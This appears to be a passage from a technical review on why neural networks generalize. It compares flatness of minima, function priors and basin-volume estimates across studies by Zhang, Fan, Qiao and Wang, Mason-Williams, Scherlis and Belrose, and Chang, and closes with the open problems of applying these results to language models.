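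They measured sharpness when a network first reached zero training error. For the prior, they defined a function as the list of labels a network gives to all training and test images, and they estimated log P(f) with the Gaussian-process approximation for infinitely wide networks. In all three combinations of network and data, log P(f) followed test error closely. Flatness also correlated with test accuracy, but with much more scatter. A check with 10,000 digits gave the same pattern. They show the results in plots without correlation coefficients, so we can't say exactly how much stronger the correlation is for log P(f) than for flatness.

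A bound that David McAllester published in 1998 gives one reason to expect a link between the prior and test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function f that fits them all has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof resembles the counting argument for simple functions. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm). The bound sets this equal to δP(f), so the probability that any function with an error above its limit fits the data is at most δ. For m = 500 and δ = 0.05, a function that fits the data has an error of at most 24% if its prior is 10^(−50), and at most 47% if its prior is 10^(−100). These are upper limits, so a function with a tiny prior may still have a low error.

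The comparison gives log P(f) an advantage over flatness, because calculating log P(f) requires the network's answers on the test images, though not the correct labels, while sharpness depends only on the training loss. Mingard and colleagues had also found that errors on different test images are roughly independent. Each extra error therefore lowers log P(f) by a similar amount, so a tight relation between log P(f) and the number of errors is unsurprising. But errors don't have to lower P(f), so the direction of the relation is a finding about these networks.

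### What changes when the optimizer changes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with Adam and with Entropy-SGD, which adds a term to the loss that favors flat minima. Test accuracy and the priors of the learned functions hardly changed, and log P(f) predicted test error as well as before. But for the fully connected network, the correlation between flatness and test accuracy broke down, even with Entropy-SGD. With Adam, it also broke down when they measured flatness by Hessian eigenvalues.

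Three other variants of SGD had the same effect, while full-batch gradient descent behaved like plain SGD. Flatness is therefore informative even without the noise from small batches. The correlation weakened less when ResNet-50 was trained with Adam, but that test covered a narrower range because the network could not fit more than 2,500 mislabelled images. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why the optimizer matters.

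Scherlis and Belrose offer a possible reason why adaptive optimizers such as Adam might generalize worse than SGD. Simple functions have an advantage because they fill more of weight space, and an optimizer that adjusts its steps to move more evenly through the space of functions gives up part of that advantage. If so, the functions Adam finds should have lower priors, but Zhang and colleagues did not observe this. In their experiments, Adam seems to have changed where training ended within a function's region more than which function training found.

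Flatness also depends on how long training lasts. With 500 digits and no mislabelled images, the fully connected network reached zero training error after 140 passes through the data. During further training, log P(f) stayed constant while sharpness kept falling. This happens because further training pushes the network's raw outputs further from zero, which flattens the cross-entropy loss without changing any predicted label. For an example with label 1 and raw output z, the second derivative of the loss with respect to z is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))², which falls from 0.105 at z = 2 to 0.0066 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10.

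After 639 passes, Zhang and colleagues multiplied one layer's weights by 5.9 and divided the next layer's by the same factor. This left the function unchanged but made the gradients so large that the next SGD steps pushed the network away from solutions that fit the data. The prior rose briefly, since a random displacement is more likely to land on a function with a large volume. Further training brought the network back to nearly the original function. With a factor of 5.0, sharpness also rose abruptly and then fell, but the network never stopped fitting the data.

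### Flat solutions that overfit

The low curvature at large outputs also allows flat solutions to overfit. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved this for the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes) in networks with one real-valued input and one hidden layer.

Take n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and give them any labels, even the results of coin tosses. Some network outputs γ on every input of one class and −γ on every input of the other, with nearly straight lines in between. Qiao and Wang showed that its weights can be chosen so that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most a constant times

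(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ).

For n = 100, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10, 0.0004 at γ = 20 and 3 × 10^(−8) at γ = 30. A network can therefore memorize random labels and still be arbitrarily flat.

The rescaling argument shows only that a good solution can be sharp. Rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat, since in the two-weight example the largest eigenvalue, w1² + w2², never falls below 2. Under squared error, the outputs also have to stop at fixed targets instead of growing without limit. Earlier work had shown that when this kind of network fits noisy labels exactly, the solution must be sharp under squared error.

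Gradient descent does impose some flatness. Along a direction with curvature h, each step of size η multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηh. This distance grows if h exceeds 2/η, so training can settle only where the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is at most about 2/η. The overfitting solutions easily meet this condition, so it does not rule them out.

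Even so, gradient descent did not converge to them in Qiao and Wang's experiments, especially with many examples. They trained networks with 400 hidden units on 80 to 400 noisy examples, where even the most predictable labels were wrong 27% of the time. Step sizes of 0.8 or 1 led to smoother, simpler functions than a step size of 0.01 did.

They also proved that, over the range of inputs where the true label is uncertain, a flat solution must be fairly smooth, and that its expected loss there exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as many examples would cut the excess by about 60%. The theorem assumes that the outputs are bounded, that the network fits the data in this range at least as well as the true function, and that its excess loss already goes to zero at some rate. Because of that last assumption,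 the theorem shows only that flatness improves the rate at which a network generalizes.

### More data leads to sharper solutions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Raymond Fan, Bryce Sandlund and Lin Myat Ko varied the quality of the networks by adding correctly labelled training data, from 60 MNIST digits up to 60,000. They then examined every network's loss on the same 60 digits. They estimated the volume around each network by following 500 random directions until the loss exceeded 0.1.

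The networks trained on 60 digits had the largest volumes, but their average test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all the data. Fan and colleagues found the same for small training sets in their other tasks. Training on 60 digits thus ends in a large region of poor solutions and practically never finds the small regions that contain much better solutions. When the loss includes more digits, the networks trained on few digits no longer have a low loss, and their regions shrink or disappear.

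Networks trained with extra mislabelled images were usually sharper too, even when those images amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. Adding mislabelled images shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correct ones. Most sharp solutions therefore seem to be bad, but some are better than any flat solution that training finds.

This explains how Zhang and colleagues could find that sharper networks generalize worse, while Fan and colleagues found that they generalize better. In both experiments, the sharper networks had to fit more examples. The extra examples helped only if their labels were correct, which can't be determined from sharpness alone.

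The two groups also measured different kinds of volume. P(f) measures the volume of weights that give the same labels as the trained network on all training and test images, and it rises with test accuracy. The region that Fan and colleagues measured contains weights with a low loss on 60 digits, whatever labels they give to other images. This region includes many functions, so its size can fall as test accuracy rises without contradicting the results for P(f).

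When Fan and colleagues measured each network on its own training data, the volume shrank as the training set grew. The greatest distance a network could move before exceeding the loss limit was roughly proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. The table below gives the exponents and how much the distance changed when networks were trained on all of the data instead of 0.1% of it.

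| Data | Network | α | Distance with all data, as a share of the distance with 0.1% | Test accuracy with 0.1% | Test accuracy with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | −0.37 | 8% | 63.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
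| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

If a reduction to 28% applied in every direction in a network with 100,000 weights, the volume would shrink by about 55,000 orders of magnitude. On the same data, convolutional networks were more accurate and had exponents smaller in magnitude. The pattern does not hold across data sets, since the Fashion-MNIST network had the steepest decline but was far more accurate than either CIFAR-10 network.

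In two tasks, modular arithmetic and classifying points on a spiral, training on larger datasets no longer found the solution with the largest individual volume. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may have a larger combined volume, but they did not measure it. The differences were also about as large as those between random starts.

In modular arithmetic, the volume around a network fell steadily as training continued from 500 to 5,000 passes, while its test accuracy rose sharply. Earlier work on grokking, which used the Wang-Landau method, found that solutions that generalize have a larger volume than those that don't. The two results are compatible because the Wang-Landau method estimates the total volume of such solutions, while Fan and colleagues measured only the part they could reach in straight lines from one network.

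For a fixed training set, flatter solutions did generalize better in these experiments. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, led to larger volumes and slightly higher test accuracy than ordinary training. Smaller batches had the same effect.

### Sharpness and the function a task requires

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) argues that a solution's sharpness reflects the complexity of the function it computes. Some tasks need tight boundaries between classes, and a network that learns them correctly may have to be sharp.

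They tested this with 100 points on two concentric circles, one for each class. They moved the inner circle gradually closer to the outer one and trained networks from the same 100 random starts at each step. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, yet sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. When they randomized the labels instead, sharpness rose much further and test accuracy fell. A sharp solution may therefore come from a narrow gap between the classes as well as from memorization.

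They then trained the convolutional network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same ten random starts for every training method. Augmentation means training on randomly rotated and cropped copies of the images. Rescaling whole layers does not change their two main measures, at least in standard ReLU networks. The Fisher-Rao norm combines the weights with the gradients of the loss, and relative flatness combines the last layer's weights with the curvature of the loss in that layer. Despite its name, relative flatness is higher for sharper solutions.

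| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.940 | 2,903 |
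| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.571 | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest and had the lowest test accuracy. The networks with augmentation were about a hundred times sharper and far more accurate. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions, increased sharpness by these measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues explain that SAM protects against the worst change within a small neighbourhood, which does not guarantee a low value on other measures of sharpness.

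Some of the increase in sharpness may have causes other than function complexity. The augmented networks did not fit all the training images, and cross-entropy loss has more curvature when a network's predicted probabilities are further from 0 and 1, so part of their sharpness may come from their higher training loss. The networks without augmentation fitted all the images, and in them weight decay and SAM raised sharpness by a factor of only about two to four. Weight decay also limits how large the outputs can grow, which could account for some of that increase.

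Another experiment randomized the labels of some or all CIFAR-10 training images. The Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47. Mason-Williams and colleagues calculated both measures on the original labels, which the networks trained on random labels mostly get wrong. These networks are far from a minimum of the original loss, so their high Fisher-Rao norm is little evidence of how sharp their solutions are for the labels they learned.

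Higher sharpness did not always go with higher accuracy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood of weights in which SAM tries to keep the loss low, test accuracy rose to 83.5% and then fell to 62.9%, while the Fisher-Rao norm rose throughout, from 8.7 to 14.8. With the smallest neighbourhood, the network was flatter than the baseline and slightly more accurate. SAM alone also lowered the Fisher-Rao norm on TinyImageNet, which has more classes. They conclude that no level of sharpness is best for every task, and they leave open whether the learned function causes the sharpness.

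### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that random initial weights fall in the neighbourhood of a trained network, a region around its weights where networks behave almost identically to it. They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities, and usually allow a divergence of at most 0.01. If the trained network has weights θ, its neighbourhood contains all weights reachable from θ in a straight line without exceeding this limit.

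They follow many random directions u up to the distance r(u) where the divergence reaches the limit, add up the initialization density p along each line, and average the results:

probability = A_N × average of ∫ p(θ + ru) r^(N−1) dr, with r from 0 to r(u).

Here N is the number of weights and A_N is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. The factor r^(N−1) is there because the surface grows with distance, and it gives the longest directions enormous influence.

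For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(360,000,000), based on the model's predictions for 20 text sequences. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one. The probability may be this low partly because the trained weights lie far out in the initialization distribution, where the density is very low. The estimate is also likely to be too small, because randomly chosen directions usually miss those in which the measured region extends farthest.

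On a logarithmic scale, the average over directions is almost equal to the largest single sample, and taking more samples of the same kind hardly helps. But large overestimates are extremely unlikely, because the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m) by Markov's inequality. So if two ways of choosing directions give different estimates for the same network, the larger is almost certainly more accurate. For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose chose directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. This raised the estimates considerably, but nobody knows how far below the true values they still are.

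Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because the volume estimates could be too low by different amounts. Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both had a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller estimated volume, whether or not they used the improved directions. Its estimated volume had been larger for much of training, before falling below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when their losses on new images also moved apart.

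Pythia's estimated volume shrank throughout training, as expected when a network learns more. A larger volume can therefore indicate a better network only if the networks being compared fit the data about equally well.

The volume around one network is also only part of P(f). Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their weights, gives a different weight setting that computes the same function. For the n = 7 network with two hidden layers of 40 units, there are (40!)², or about 7 × 10^95, such orderings. The prior includes the volume around all of them, as well as around any solutions that compute the same function in a different way.

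### When a preference for simple functions helps

On truth tables, a bias towards simple functions helps with simple targets and hurts on parity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) tests whether the effect of simplicity bias also depends on the task in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text.

They could not list the functions these models compute, so they measured simplicity through the models' responses to images. They split images into low-frequency parts, such as gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency parts, such as fine texture. They gradually blended one image into another in a single frequency band and recorded how much the model's output changed. Their measure of simplicity bias is sensitivity to low frequencies divided by sensitivity to high frequencies.

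To vary the bias, they replaced the ReLU units in CLIP's ResNet versions with smoother ones. In fine-tuned models based on ResNet-50, the smoothest setting barely changed low-frequency sensitivity, from 3.28 to 3.22, but reduced high-frequency sensitivity from 2.06 to 1.33, so the ratio of low to high rose from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on blending whole images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The effect was less regular in the larger ResNet-101. In the transformer versions, which have no ReLU units, they rescaled the signals in each layer instead.

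Models with a stronger simplicity bias performed better when the test images came from a different source than the training images. They were also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause an error, when those attacks were designed on another model. More complex models were more robust to attacks designed directly against them. The transformers started with a stronger simplicity bias, generally needed less strengthening of it, and sometimes did best with a weaker one.

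Earlier work on synthetic data linked an excessive simplicity bias to poor performance on data from new sources, but Chang and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP. The difference may depend on whether the simple features in the training data remain reliable in the new data. A simple rule that classifies photographs by their background, for example, will fail when the background changes.

Chang and colleagues' results are correlations, and smoother units may affect performance for reasons other than simplicity. Low-frequency sensitivity is also different from the LZ complexity of a truth table, and nobody has shown that a CLIP model's prior favours functions that are simple by this measure. The results support the view that the best bias depends on the task, but they don't show whether the bias of random weights causes the benefit.

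### From truth tables to language models

Applying the findings on Boolean functions to large language models would still take several more steps. The comparisons of training frequencies with the posterior included only one set of texts, film reviews that networks sorted into two classes.

A language model predicts probabilities for the next word or part of a word. The same words can have several correct continuations, so the model doesn't normally reach zero error on its training text, and the posterior that keeps only functions with a perfect fit no longer applies. One could instead compare models by their loss or by how similar their predictions are, but the result might depend on the chosen cutoff. It is also unknown whether training and random sampling would still agree.

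The number of training runs required is a more practical obstacle. Mingard and colleagues trained a small network a million times to compare frequencies on 100 digits, which is infeasible for a large language model. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia covers only the region around a single trained model and does not measure training frequency. Fan and colleagues do not know whether their relation between volume and the amount of data holds for language models.

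Flatness would not be a safe substitute for these missing measurements. Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, and Adam was one of the optimizers that broke the link between flatness and test error on digits. The link held up better in ResNet-50, and language models might differ from both.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct test. They would estimate the volume of a behaviour's basin of attraction, and so its training frequency, and compare that frequency with the behaviour's prior volume. To avoid training the model thousands of times, they propose tracking how small changes to the starting weights affect the trained weights. They have not yet made the comparison.
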